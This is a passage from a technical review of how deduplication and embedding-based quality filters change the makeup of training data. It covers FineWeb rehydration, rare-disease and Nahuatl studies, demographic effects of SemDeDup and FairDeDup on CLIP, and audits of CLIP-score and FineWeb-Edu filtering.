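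"Worse" here means lower scores on eight tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the team's own reading of samples supported this judgment. But pages that appeared in only one snapshot could also include the website of a small community group that soon closed, and those tests wouldn't measure the value of such pages.

### Restoring weight with duplicate counts

*FineWeb2*, the project's multilingual successor, deduplicates across all snapshots but then uses the number of copies to restore some of the lost weight. The team calls this "rehydration". It works as follows:

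1. MinHash keeps one page from each group of near-identical pages in a language and records the size of the group.
2. Rule-based quality filters remove some of the remaining pages.
3. The team calculates the share of pages that the filters removed at each group size.
4. Pages from the group size with the lowest removal rate appear ten times in the training data. Pages from sizes with an above-average removal rate appear once, and the rest get a weight in between.

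For example, suppose the filters remove 40% of all pages but only 20% at the best group size. If the weights change linearly between those points, a group size with a 30% removal rate gets a weight of 5.5.

In French, the filters removed an above-average share of both the pages without copies and the most copied pages. The team saw the same pattern in most languages it checked. Tang and colleagues had earlier given the highest weight to pages with over 1,000 copies, but these results suggest that such pages are often poor. Rehydration generally improved test scores, even in languages where deduplication alone had made little difference.

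Both FineWeb projects used MinHash, which matches wording, but semantic deduplication affects weight in the same way. Any method that keeps one item from each group gives a group of 500 pages the same weight as a page that had no match. Developers could record the size of semantic groups too.

The link between group size and quality may not hold for groups of semantic neighbors. A page has 50 near-identical copies because people republished it or because it stayed online through many crawls, but it may have 50 semantic neighbors only because it covers a popular subject. Repeating the remaining page also can't restore different texts that the software removed by mistake. If false matches left only one of 50 accounts of an illness, rehydration would repeat that account several times in the training data, and under SemDeDup's usual rule the account would probably be an unusual one.

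### Rare diseases and scarce languages

Removing copies of common material should give rare material more weight, so a model might learn the rare material better. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (Lazem and Teahan, 2026) tested this on text that a language model had extracted from 167,034 patient histories. The extraction software attached the patient's history to many of the facts it recorded, so each history appeared 42.8 times on average and up to 83 times in the most complex cases. Only 10.9% of the 2.51 billion tokens were unique content.

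Researchers trained a medical language model further on either the original text or a deduplicated version of the same length. They then tested how well each resulting model recognized the names of diseases that were common in the text, rare in it or absent from it. The table shows the change in F1 after deduplication, averaged over three training runs.

| Test | Common diseases | Rare diseases | Unseen diseases | All |
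|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-Disease | +0.026 | +0.012 | +0.035 | +0.029 |
| BC5CDR-Disease | +0.019 | −0.012 | +0.008 | +0.014 |

Deduplication helped overall, but not reliably with rare diseases. On the first test, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on rare diseases ran from −0.028 to +0.041, which includes zero. On the second, the effect was positive after shorter training and negative after longer training. Lazem and Teahan had expected deduplication to help particularly with rare diseases, but report finding no such benefit.

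The gain on unseen diseases can't come from giving those diseases more weight, since they appear in neither version of the text. Greater variety is a likelier cause, because a deduplicated text of the same length can hold more distinct material. The study therefore supports removing mechanical copies but gives little reason to expect that minority content will benefit most.

Some researchers have tried adding copies where text is scarce. In *Corpora Deduplication or Duplication in Natural Language Processing of Few Resourced Languages?*, Guzmán-Landa, Torres-Moreno and colleagues (2026) copied a collection of 6.6 million words in Nahuatl, an Indigenous language of Mexico, up to 30 times. They trained simple word-embedding models on the expanded collection, then compared the models' rankings of similar sentences with those of native speakers. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which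 is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

The best model, a version of FastText, improved from 0.459 to 0.495 with ten copies. A version of Word2Vec rose from 0.357 to 0.483 with 22 copies, while GloVe barely improved. The gains are probably somewhat inflated because the team picked the best number of copies using the same 30 groups of sentences it reports results for.

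Copying the whole collection is much the same as training for longer, and it doesn't change the relative weight of any text. The results therefore suggest that small models can benefit from more passes over scarce text. They don't show the effect of repeating only the Nahuatl text in a multilingual dataset, which would also raise its weight relative to Spanish or English.

Semantic deduplication across languages could make such scarcity worse. Of the 1,868 combinations of language and script in *FineWeb2*, 1,320 get more than half their documents from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Many of those texts are translations, or cover the same subjects as pages in larger languages. If their embeddings were similar enough to count as duplicates and the software kept the English versions, a small language could lose most of its training text. The similarities Yang measured between translations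 are too low for a threshold of 0.95 to remove them, but better multilingual embeddings could raise those similarities.

### Safety notices and extremist text

Some texts that might make a model safer, such as standard product warnings, notices with a crisis-line number and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, have a great many copies. An extremist's long post about a personal ideology may exist only once. Deduplication would lower the weight of the widely copied texts and raise that of the post. This is a prediction from the arithmetic above, and no published study appears to have counted safety-relevant text before and after deduplication.

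How deduplication changes the ratio of extremist to protective text depends on the average number of copies of each. If protective texts average 20 copies and extremist texts average 2, perfect deduplication multiplies the ratio by ten. If supporters repost the same manifestos so often that extremist texts average 40 copies, it halves the ratio.

The available descriptions of heavily copied text don't show which case is more realistic. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) gives licenses and common spam as examples of the larger groups of duplicates. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists web templates, announcements, copyright notices and quotations. Much of this material is neither protective nor dangerous. Texts that appear once also include much harmless writing, such as diaries and local news, and its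 weight increases by the same factor as that of a unique extremist post.

What gets removed also depends on whether the software compares whole documents or passages. A crisis-line notice usually appears at the end of a longer page, such as a news report about a suicide. Software that compares whole documents keeps the notice wherever it keeps the page. Software that removes repeated passages can delete the notice alone, but often only if the passage is long enough. The RefinedWeb pipeline removed repeated passages of more than 50 tokens, and the Olmo 3 pipeline removed those of 500 bytes or more. Both would keep a one-line notice unless the text around it was also repeated, but they might remove a long paragraph listing several helplines.

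Semantic deduplication could remove protective text that these methods leave alone. For example, many charities publish advice on how to talk to someone who is suicidal, and their pages may have very similar embeddings even though each charity uses its own words. The same applies to pages that restate a harmful idea, such as a popular conspiracy theory.

Removing most copies of a standard warning may have little effect on a model's general caution. Chai and Xiong found that more predictable sources lost value faster with repetition, so a model probably learns almost nothing from the ten-thousandth copy of a stock phrase. Exact details are easier to lose, because models seldom memorize text that appears rarely. A model trained on only one copy of a crisis-line number might still advise people to call for help but give the wrong number.

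## What semantic deduplication does to demographic groups in image data

For *FairDeDup*, a team from Oregon State University and Adobe trained image models with and without semantic deduplication and compared how they treated demographic groups. The model trained on deduplicated data had larger gender gaps, while the results for skin tone, race and age were mixed. Most of the changes were small, and each comes from a single training run.

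### Three versions of one dataset

The team used LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images, of which about 375 million were still available. They trained one CLIP model on the full collection, one on a half selected by SemDeDup using 50,000 clusters, and one on a half selected by FairDeDup, their variant of SemDeDup that uses a different rule to decide which image to keep.

Each model made 16 passes over its data, so the full-data model trained for 183,000 steps and the other two for only about half as many. Comparing the full-data model with the SemDeDup model therefore mixes the effect of the deletions with the effect of shorter training. The comparison between SemDeDup and FairDeDup doesn't have this problem.

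### Recognizing what people do

The first test used FACET, a set of about 32,000 photos in which reviewers labeled people with one of 52 classes, such as doctor or nurse, and recorded their apparent gender, skin tone and age. The team made a separate crop of each of 49,551 people. Each model then matched every crop to the most similar caption, such as "A photo of a nurse".

Recall is the share of a group that the model labels correctly. If a model recognizes 75% of the nurses who look feminine and 60% of those who look masculine, the recall gap for nurses is 0.15. The team calculated this gap, regardless of which group did better, for every class with at least 25 people in each group, and reported the average and the largest gap.

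| Groups compared | Gap | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine | Average | .104 | .113 | .109 |
| | Largest | .303 | .346 | .298 |
| Lighter and darker skin | Average | .100 | .112 | .105 |
| | Largest | .354 | .342 | .320 |
| Middle-aged and younger | Average | .063 | .059 | .075 |
| | Largest | .268 | .230 | .225 |
| Middle-aged and older | Average | .098 | .096 | .087 |
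| | Largest | .252 | .248 | .153 |

With SemDeDup, both gender gaps grew. The average skin-tone gap also grew, but the largest skin-tone gap shrank. All four age gaps shrank at least slightly.

Small classes make these figures noisy. If a model's true recall is 60% for both groups in a class, and each group has 25 people, the measured gap will still average about .11 by chance. All three models were tested on the same data, so they share much of this error. But in a group of 25, one photo changes recall by 4 percentage points, which is nearly the whole rise in the largest gender gap. The paper doesn't identify the classes with the largest gaps or give their sizes.

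### Searching for faces

The second test used about 11,000 faces from FairFace, a dataset balanced across seven racial groups. The team searched it with 240 captions that should have nothing to do with demographics, such as "A photo of a smart person", and looked at the top 1,000 results for each. A group's skew is

skew = ln(share of the results / share of the dataset)

Suppose half the faces are of women, but only 400 of the top 1,000 results are. The skew is ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.22 for women and ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 for men. A skew of zero means a group appears in proportion to its numbers. The table gives the average size of the skew for the least and most favored groups in each search.

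| Attribute | Group | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Least favored | .159 | .223 | .182 |
| | Most favored | .123 | .153 | .125 |
| Race | Least favored | .545 | .583 | .513 |
| | Most favored | .432 | .401 | .372 |
| Age | Least favored | .618 | .702 | .647 |
| | Most favored | .241 | .224 | .296 |

In a typical search, the less favored gender got about 85% of its proportional share from the full-data model and 80% from the SemDeDup model. For race and age, the least favored group did worse after SemDeDup, but the most favored group's advantage shrank. As with the recall gaps, these averages don't show which groups gained or lost.

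Ordinary benchmarks barely reflected these changes. On the six the paper highlights, SemDeDup changed scores by less than half a percentage point and FairDeDup by at most 0.8 points. Top-five accuracy on ImageNet, for example, fell from 89.9% to 89.7% with either method.

Some of the other benchmarks changed much more. In *FairDeDup*'s supplement, accuracy with SemDeDup fell from 89.3% to 85.8% at identifying pet breeds and rose from 39.0% to 54.7% at reading handwritten digits. On a set of retinal scans, the model trained on the full data scored 6.5%, the SemDeDup model 32.1% and the FairDeDup model 6.7%. A general-purpose image model's accuracy on one narrow task can evidently change a lot for no obvious reason, and some of the changes in the demographic tests could be of this kind.

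### Which groups lost images

LAION-400M had no demographic labels at the time, so the team couldn't measure how many images of each group SemDeDup had removed. They instead deduplicated the labeled FACET images, using 50 clusters and repeating the process with ten random seeds. They used "minority" for everyone outside the category they treated as the majority, although people with darker skin or an "other" label made up slightly more than half of the images.

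| Attribute | Minority share before | After SemDeDup | After FairDeDup | Minority survival rate ÷ majority survival rate, SemDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 32.92% | 31.91% | 32.29% | 0.955 |
| Skin tone | 51.28% | 50.46% | 51.06% | 0.968 |
| Age | 44.74% | 43.62% | 44.06% | 0.956 |

The last column is calculated from the shares. The paper doesn't give the removal rate for this test, but if SemDeDup removed half the images, it kept about 48.5% of the gender minority's images and 50.8% of the majority's. FairDeDup recovered about 40% of the lost share for gender and age, and nearly three-quarters for skin tone. The differences between the two methods were statistically significant over the ten repeats, but the repeats all used the same photos, so they are little evidence about other collections.

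A lower survival rate can come from wrongful deletions or from more true copies. FACET has far more labeled people than photos, so many crops must share a photo. Some apparent duplicates may therefore be different people, such as two nurses standing side by side.

SemDeDup normally keeps the images farthest from the center of a cluster, which should help groups that look unusual within it, but the minority groups' shares still fell. If CLIP places photos of women closer together than photos of men, more of the women's photos may have been removed as duplicates, though the researchers didn't measure this.

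Researchers could now repeat the count on LAION-400M itself. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to label the apparent gender and ethnicity of nearly 200 million people in the collection. About 42% were labeled as men and 35% as women, with the rest mixed or unclear. No one appears to have compared these labels before and after semantic deduplication.

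### How a small shift could matter

The average gender gap in FACET rose by 0.9 percentage points, about as much as the minority share fell in the composition test. The largest gap rose by 4.3 points. These figures don't measure how strongly models respond to a change in composition, because the models were trained on LAION, while the composition test used FACET. The minority share in LAION could have fallen by more or less, or risen.

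Deduplication can greatly change a demographic group's share of the photos of one subject even when the group's share of the whole dataset hardly changes. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 photos of people, 33,000 of them women, and includes 1,000 photos of firefighters, 100 of them women. Deduplication removes 80 of the 100 photos of female firefighters and half of the photos in every other group. Women's share of the whole dataset falls only from 33% to 32.96%, but their share of the firefighter photos falls from 10% to 4.3%.

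*CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang et al., 2024) distinguishes "representation bias", an imbalance in the overall numbers of each group, from "association bias", a link between a group and something else, such as an occupation. It also describes how associations could spread. Even if a dataset has equal numbers of male and female pilots, a model might associate pilots with men because cockpits resemble machines, and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data.

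There is good evidence that such links in the data carry over into models. Girrbach and colleagues calculated how often women appeared in images captioned with each of more than 2,000 words for social roles and occupations. These frequencies explained 57% to 71% of the variation in how strongly a CLIP model associated those words with women or men. The correlation across words is strong, but it doesn't show how changing the data would affect the model.

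Which caption survives deduplication could matter too. In LAION-400M, people who appear Middle Eastern are about three times as common in images with crime-related captions as in the collection overall. When the same news photo appears with several captions, SemDeDup ignores the text, so the caption it keeps may or may not mention a crime.

A deleted image's caption often contains information that the captioned image kept in its place lacks. In *VL-Dedup*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 187 deletions made by a method that keeps one captioned image per cluster. Two AI auditors found that between 70 and 141 of the deletions lost a fact, depending on how strictly they counted.

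*Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) reports that a small number of training examples often accounts for much of a model's error on the group it performs worst on. According to *Pythia* (2023), bias research has firmly established that deep learning models tend to exaggerate the social biases in their training data.

On the other hand, some models change little when they lose data. In *Exploring and Exploiting Stability in Latent Flow Matching*, Briq, Kamp and colleagues (2026) trained one image generator on a full set of celebrity portraits and another on half of the set, chosen by taking equal numbers from each cluster of CLIP embeddings. Starting from the same random noise, the two generators produced very similar faces. These generators are a different kind of model from CLIP, but the result is a reason not to assume that every deletion matters.

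### What a single run can show

Training starts from random weights and processes the data in random order, so two models trained on identical data will differ. *FairDeDup* reports one model for each version of the dataset and doesn't estimate how much the gaps vary between runs.

Studies of text models suggest that this variation can be large. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compares training runs of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seed. A measure of gender bias averaged 0.45 with a spread of 0.11 between seeds, about twice the spread expected if the pretraining run made no difference. In *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022), bias scores for individual professions correlated at only about 0.60 between runs with different seeds. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) reviews similar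 results, including one in which some bias-reduction methods no longer showed a significant benefit once researchers accounted for randomness.

CLIP may vary more or less than these models. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained over 150 CLIP models, with three seeds for each setup, which shows that repeated runs are feasible, at least with smaller models.

All six gender measures in *FairDeDup* got worse after SemDeDup, including a third measure of skew and the difference between the largest and average recall gaps, neither of which is in the tables above. This makes it less likely that an error in any one test explains the result. But all six measures come from the same two models, so an unlucky training run could have affected them all.

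Shorter training is another possible cause. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that longer training increased association bias in CLIP, so halving the training should, if anything, have reduced the gender gap. But association bias is a different measure from recall, so their finding doesn't rule out shorter training as a cause.

A model trained on a random half of LAION-400M would have helped separate the effect of SemDeDup's choices from the effect of a smaller dataset. *Different Defects, Different Effects* (Dias, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of control for face recognition, though it found duplicates with image hashes, not embeddings. Removing near-identical photos, 15.4% of the total, raised average accuracy from 97.20% to 97.27%. Removing the same number of photos of each person at random gave 97.18%, so the benefit came from removing duplicates and not just from having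 fewer photos.

The *FairDeDup* results are a good reason to test for gender effects, but they are weak evidence that semantic deduplication usually causes them. For skin tone, race and age, the results don't support a general claim in either direction.

### How FairDeDup chooses an image

FairDeDup embeds and clusters the images as SemDeDup does. It then uses written descriptions of groups of people to decide which image to keep:

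1. The developers list the groups they want the dataset to represent. The team used 110, such as "old latino woman" and "person with dark skin".
2. CLIP embeds three short captions for each group, such as "A photo of a black man", and the software averages them into one embedding called a prototype.
3. Within a cluster, the software picks an image it hasn't processed yet and finds all the images above the similarity threshold. These form a neighborhood.
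4. From the first neighborhood, it keeps the image with the highest average similarity to all the prototypes.
5. It keeps a running average of how similar the kept images are to each prototype. From each later neighborhood, it keeps the image most similar to the prototype with the lowest running average.
6. It marks the whole neighborhood as processed and repeats until none are left.

This invented example has three neighborhoods, each with two images of doctors, and only two prototypes, "woman" and "man". Each pair of numbers gives an image's similarity to "woman", then to "man".

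| Neighborhood | First image | Second image | Kept | Running averages afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20, .26 | .25, .20 | First, with the higher average | .20, .26 |
| 2 | .19, .27 | .26, .19 | Second, because "woman" is lower | .23, .225 |
| 3 | .18, .28 | .27, .18 | First, because "man" is lower | .213, .243 |

The software keeps separate running averages for each cluster. Otherwise it could make up for a shortage of female doctors by keeping extra female nurses, which would balance the totals but strengthen the stereotype. The selection step took about an hour on a machine with 32 processors, so it adds little computation to deduplication.

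FairDeDup did better than SemDeDup on every measure of gender, skin tone and race. It had less racial skew than the full-data model, but slightly larger average gaps for gender and skin tone.

The age results were less favorable. The average gap between middle-aged and younger people was .075, compared with .059 for SemDeDup and .063 for the full data. In the face searches, the skew toward the most favored age group was .296, also higher than with SemDeDup or the full data.

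The list of groups may be part of the reason. Of the 110 descriptions, 58 refer to young people, children or babies and 26 to old people, but none refer to middle age. In a cluster of adult doctors, "southeast asian baby" could easily have the lowest running average throughout, and the software would then keep choosing the image that CLIP rated most similar to that description. The team doesn't offer this explanation, and testing it would require training another model with a different list.

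### Clusters, embeddings and labels

FairDeDup can choose only among the images in one neighborhood, so if they all show men, it keeps an image of a man. The paper gives the example of dancers split into two clusters, one of women and one of men. The software processes each cluster separately, so the final balance of women and men depends on how many photos each cluster had and how many of those were duplicates. Such splits occur in practice, and the paper's supplement shows clusters of stock portraits already separated by apparent gender and age.

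CLIP's biases also affect the method. If CLIP strongly associates firefighters with men, it may give an image of a female firefighter a low similarity to "woman", and the software could then fail to select that image when it is supposed to keep more images of women.

Finally, the labels describe how people look to reviewers, not how they identify themselves. Most gender labels are binary, and the datasets don't cover attributes such as disability or national origin. Apparent ethnicity is also hard to label consistently. When Girrbach and colleagues had two people label it in the same 648 images, Cohen's kappa was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A change of one percentage point is small compared with this disagreement, although labeling errors matter less if they are equally common before and after deduplication.

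### Later studies and text models

No replication of the *FairDeDup* training runs appears to have been published. Liu and colleagues describe FairDeDup but don't test it. *AdaDeDup* (2025), which presents another way to remove redundant images, urges developers to check how pruning affects different groups but leaves adding fairness measures to the method for future work. Developers still use semantic deduplication. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), the report on an image generator, describes comparing embeddings within 16,000 clusters and removing about 20% of the images.

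No published study appears to have trained text models with and without semantic deduplication and compared how they treat demographic groups. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (Belem, Seshadri and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. It tested Pythia, a family of language models with versions trained on the same collection of text before and after deduplication, but that deduplication removed near-identical text, not semantic duplicates.

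The test uses pairs of sentences such as "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here". A model passes on a pair if it gives neither version more than 1.65 times the probability of the other. The table shows how deduplication changed the pass rate, in percentage points, on the team's own short sentences and on a selection from Winobias, an older test about occupations.

| Model size (parameters) | Short sentences | Winobias |
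|---|---|---|
| 70 million | +6.7 | +7.8 |
| 160 million | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| 410 million | −17.1 | −2.0 |
| 1.4 billion | −5.5 | −3.7 |
| 2.8 billion | +4.6 | −1.5 |
| 6.9 billion | +6.5 | −3.9 |
| 12 billion | −11.7 | −1.5 |

Belem and colleagues found no consistent trend. On Winobias, six of the seven models did slightly worse after deduplication, but the selection had only 409 sentence pairs, so a change of 1.5 points is about six pairs. Deduplication also didn't consistently shift the models toward one gender. After deduplication, the 12-billion-parameter model favored "she" more strongly in the short sentences but "he" more strongly in Winobias.

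Differences between training runs could explain much of this. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten training runs at each of five model sizes, which researchers could use to measure how much these scores vary by chance.

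## Which content embedding-based filters remove

Semantic deduplication keeps at least one item from every cluster of similar items, but an embedding-based filter can remove a whole cluster if every item in it scores too low. For images, developers commonly use CLIP to check whether a picture matches its caption. For text, they commonly train a small model to estimate a document's "quality" from its embedding. Audits of both designs have found that some groups lose more content than others, but several of the best-known text audits tested filters that don't use embeddings.

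### How CLIP-score filtering works

Many web images come with alt text, a description meant for people who use screen readers. Much of it makes poor training data. Some descriptions consist of a word like "blank", and website owners write others mainly to attract search engines. CLIP-score filtering tries to remove the bad captions. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, describe the procedure behind the LAION datasets and DataComp, a benchmark for building image–caption datasets:

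1. Developers collect images with alt text from Common Crawl and do some basic cleaning. DataComp removes exact duplicates and pairs that other classifiers flag as sexual or toxic.
2. CLIP turns each image into one embedding and its caption into another.
3. The software computes the cosine similarity of the two.
4. It keeps the pair if the similarity is above a threshold.

LAION-400M removed image-text pairs whose CLIP embeddings had a cosine similarity below 0.3. DataComp keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest similarity, which puts the cutoff at 0.281 with one version of CLIP and 0.243 with a larger one. Developers chose these cutoffs because the resulting models did well on tests such as ImageNet.

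A low CLIP score can mean that the caption describes the picture poorly, or that CLIP embedded the caption or the picture poorly. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images with English text, so an accurate Thai caption for a photo of a market may score lower than a vague English one.

### What the filter removed from DataComp

Hong and colleagues applied the 0.243 cutoff to 12.8 million pairs from DataComp and kept 3.84 million. They then compared pass rates, the share of pairs that met the cutoff.

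English captions had the highest pass rate of any common language, at 48%. Since 30% of all pairs passed, the English share must have risen from 35.5% of captions to about 57%, and captions in other languages must have passed about 20% of the time. Spanish, Dutch and French were among the next most likely to pass. Pairs from non-Western websites also passed less often, but this gap was smaller among English captions and sometimes disappeared, so language explains much of it.

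Captions containing "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual", "transgender" or "homosexual" passed the filter much less often than captions with other identity terms. Those other terms include some with high pass rates, such as "woman" and "women", whose captions passed 61% of the time, twice the overall rate. The pattern resembles that of toxicity filters, even though OpenAI didn't train CLIP to detect toxicity.

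The filter also affected which words appear together. Captions with "technology" or "career" passed more often if they mentioned men, and captions with "queen" or "girl" passed more often if they mentioned women. A filter can therefore strengthen a stereotype even if it keeps the same number of captions about each gender.

Stock photo websites gained the most weight, with a pass rate 20 percentage points above that of any other category of website. The filter did little to exclude websites that an outside service had classed as pornographic, violent or extremist. About 25% of their pairs passed, compared with 30% overall. The filter was better at removing explicit captions, but 11 of the 211 identified still passed.

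### Exclusion amplification

Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for cases where an already underrepresented group also passes the filter less often. Their main example is gender. They ran Amazon's face analysis software on 100,000 images and studied the roughly 11,000 in which it detected exactly one face. Images of faces labeled male outnumbered those of faces labeled female by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% after.

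The change follows from the ratio of the two pass rates:

ratio after = ratio before × (male pass rate / female pass rate)

The filter multiplied the male-to-female ratio of these images by 1.153, raising it from 1.421 to 1.639. The male pass rate was about 3.8 percentage points higher, which implies pass rates of roughly 28.6% for male images and 24.8% for female images. The female share fell from 41.3% to 37.9%. A second filter with the same bias would leave 89% more male than female images.

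Among faces that the software judged to be under 20, female faces were more common than male faces and passed the filter more often. The reverse was true for faces judged to be over 20.

A second labeling method gave a smaller effect. The team compared the faces' CLIP embeddings with those of photos whose subjects had reported their own gender and race. With this method, 28% of male and 25% of female images passed the filter, and the male surplus grew from 26% to 39%.

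The filter amplified existing imbalances in gender and language, but not consistently in race. The second method labeled two-thirds of the faces as White, but White faces had the second-lowest pass rate. Asian faces had the lowest pass rate and Black faces the highest.

### The limits of imputed labels

DataComp doesn't record anyone's gender, race or sexuality, so software inferred all of these labels from words or appearance. Keywords can be misleading, and Hong and colleagues dropped "black" and "white" from their analysis because the words mostly described clothes. The face software assigns only two genders, and such software makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. The second method uses CLIP to label images that CLIP is also filtering, so the labels and the scores could share errors.

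Even with perfect labels, researchers couldn't tell why a group's pass rate is low. Images of one group may come more often from websites with careless alt text, and a fair filter would then remove more of them. To find out whether CLIP itself treats groups differently, researchers would have to change only the person in the picture or the identity word in the caption, then compare the scores. Hong and colleagues leave such causal tests to later work. They measured how filtering changes the dataset, and a model trained on that dataset will be exposed to the change whatever its cause.

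### How FineWeb-Edu's classifier works

The best-documented text filter of this kind produced FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from the FineWeb dataset. Penedo and colleagues built it in five steps:

1. They asked a language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, to rate the educational value of 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5.
2. An existing embedding model, Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, turned each page into an embedding.
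3. They trained a linear regression on 410,000 of the ratings to predict the rating from the embedding, without changing the embedding model. They used the other 50,000 pages to check the result.
4. The classifier scored all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, which took 6,000 GPU-hours.
5. They rounded the scores to whole numbers and kept pages with at least 3.

The scoring formula is simply

score = w · e + b

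where e is the page's embedding, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. The filter can therefore use only what the embedding captures. If two pages have almost the same embedding, they get almost the same score, even if one is accurate and the other isn't. Because of the rounding, the real cutoff is about 2.5.

After filtering, FineWeb-Edu contained 1.3 trillion tokens. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on a model trained on FineWeb-Edu, says the filtering removed about 92% of the data.

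The filter can go wrong if the classifier's scores differ from Llama's or if Llama's differ from people's. Penedo and colleagues report an F1 of 82% for the classifier against Llama's scores at the threshold of 3. The classifier also accepts at most 512 tokens, so *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) scores a long text in pieces and averages the results.

### How the examples define quality

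The instructions to Llama determine which pages score well for FineWeb-Edu. A page gets its first point for including some basic information relevant to education, and its third for introducing key concepts from school curricula. The fourth goes to pages that resemble a textbook chapter, and the fifth to pages perfectly suited to teaching children, with no complex content. The team aimed at school level so that Llama wouldn't favor highly technical pages. A moving account of a refugee's journey or a careful argument about euthanasia could easily score 2, because neither resembles a school lesson.

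Other filters define quality with a set of reference documents. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. Developers embed the reference documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages, then train a classifier to tell them apart. They score each web page by the classifier's estimated probability that the page came from the reference set, and keep the highest-scoring fraction.

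This doesn't select the pages most typical of the reference set. If p_ref is how common a kind of page is in the reference set and p_web is how common it is on the web, an ideal classifier gives it the score

s = p_ref / (p_ref + p_web)

The following shares are invented.

| Kind of page | Share of reference set | Share of web | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science explainers | 20% | 2% | 0.91 |
| Recipes | 50% | 40% | 0.56 |
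| Product pages | 30% | 58% | 0.34 |

A developer who keeps the top 2% gets only science explainers, even though half the reference set is recipes, because the filter gives higher scores to text that is more common in the reference set than on the web. Writing by a small community will score well if it makes up a larger share of the reference set than of the web. If the reference set contains none of it, it will score close to zero, however good it is.

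Nait Saada and colleagues found this effect in trained models. With two of their reference sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted the reference documents worse than models trained on unfiltered data. As the filter became stricter, models got better at predicting the highest-scoring tenth of one reference set but much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring tenth.

Developers choose different references. The first LLaMA model used Wikipedia. The DataComp-LM team used answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and a set of instructions and responses. *MiniCPM4* (2025) lists pages that a language model rated highly, instruction data, real teaching materials and machine-written textbooks. For German text, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) trains separate scorers for coherence, information value and educational quality, so developers can see why a page failed.

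### Writing style

A page's style can affect its score even if its content stays the same. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information. They scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar ones from NVIDIA.

| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Increase |
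|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 0.30 |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | 0.43 |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 0.41 |

With a threshold of 3, about 5% to 7% of the pages went from failing to passing, depending on the classifier. That is a large share for a filter that keeps less than a tenth of its input. The FineWeb-Edu classifier's average score rose in all 26 subject areas tested.

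Some of the increase is intended, because the instructions to Llama reward clear, organized writing. But a filter that rewards one style also removes useful content written in another, such as a nurse's explanation of wound care in a chatty forum post.

In the same study, students scored 100 pages using Llama's instructions. Their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of a newer Llama model. The team had chosen pages whose classifier scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

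### Mentions of women and men

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven text filters on five samples of about 103,000 English web pages each. In these pages, they identified mentions of people listed in Wikidata, an open database linked to Wikipedia, and grouped the people by gender and by Western or post-colonial origin. The table shows the percentage of each group's mentions that each filter removed.

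| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check toxicity classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as reference | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
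| Quality classifier, OpenWebText as reference | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

Most of the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed more mentions of women than of men, though Perspective barely distinguished between the groups. Sexual content partly explains the difference, since pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions these filters removed.

The quality classifiers removed more mentions of men than of women. With OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users recommended, women's share of all mentions rose from 21.5% to 24.7%. Stranisci and Hardmeier don't establish why.

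Most of these results are useful only as a comparison with embedding-based filters. Word lists use no embeddings. The two quality classifiers use a hash function to convert words into 1,000 numbers, so words with similar meanings don't get similar numbers. The fastText classifier is the closest to an embedding-based filter, because it averages learned lists of numbers for the words in a text, which is a simple kind of embedding. The study doesn't describe how Perspective or profanity-check represents text. A quality filter that used document embeddings could have a different effect on mentions of women.

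The quality classifiers were poor at removing toxic text, so developers can't assume that a quality filter makes text safer. The classifier based on OpenWebText kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful, which raised the flagged share of the text by about a quarter. The classifier based on Wikipedia also kept flagged sentences at a slightly higher rate than unflagged ones.

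These figures cover only people famous enough to have a Wikidata entry. They don't show what happens to text that mentions women in general, or to text that women wrote.

### African American Language

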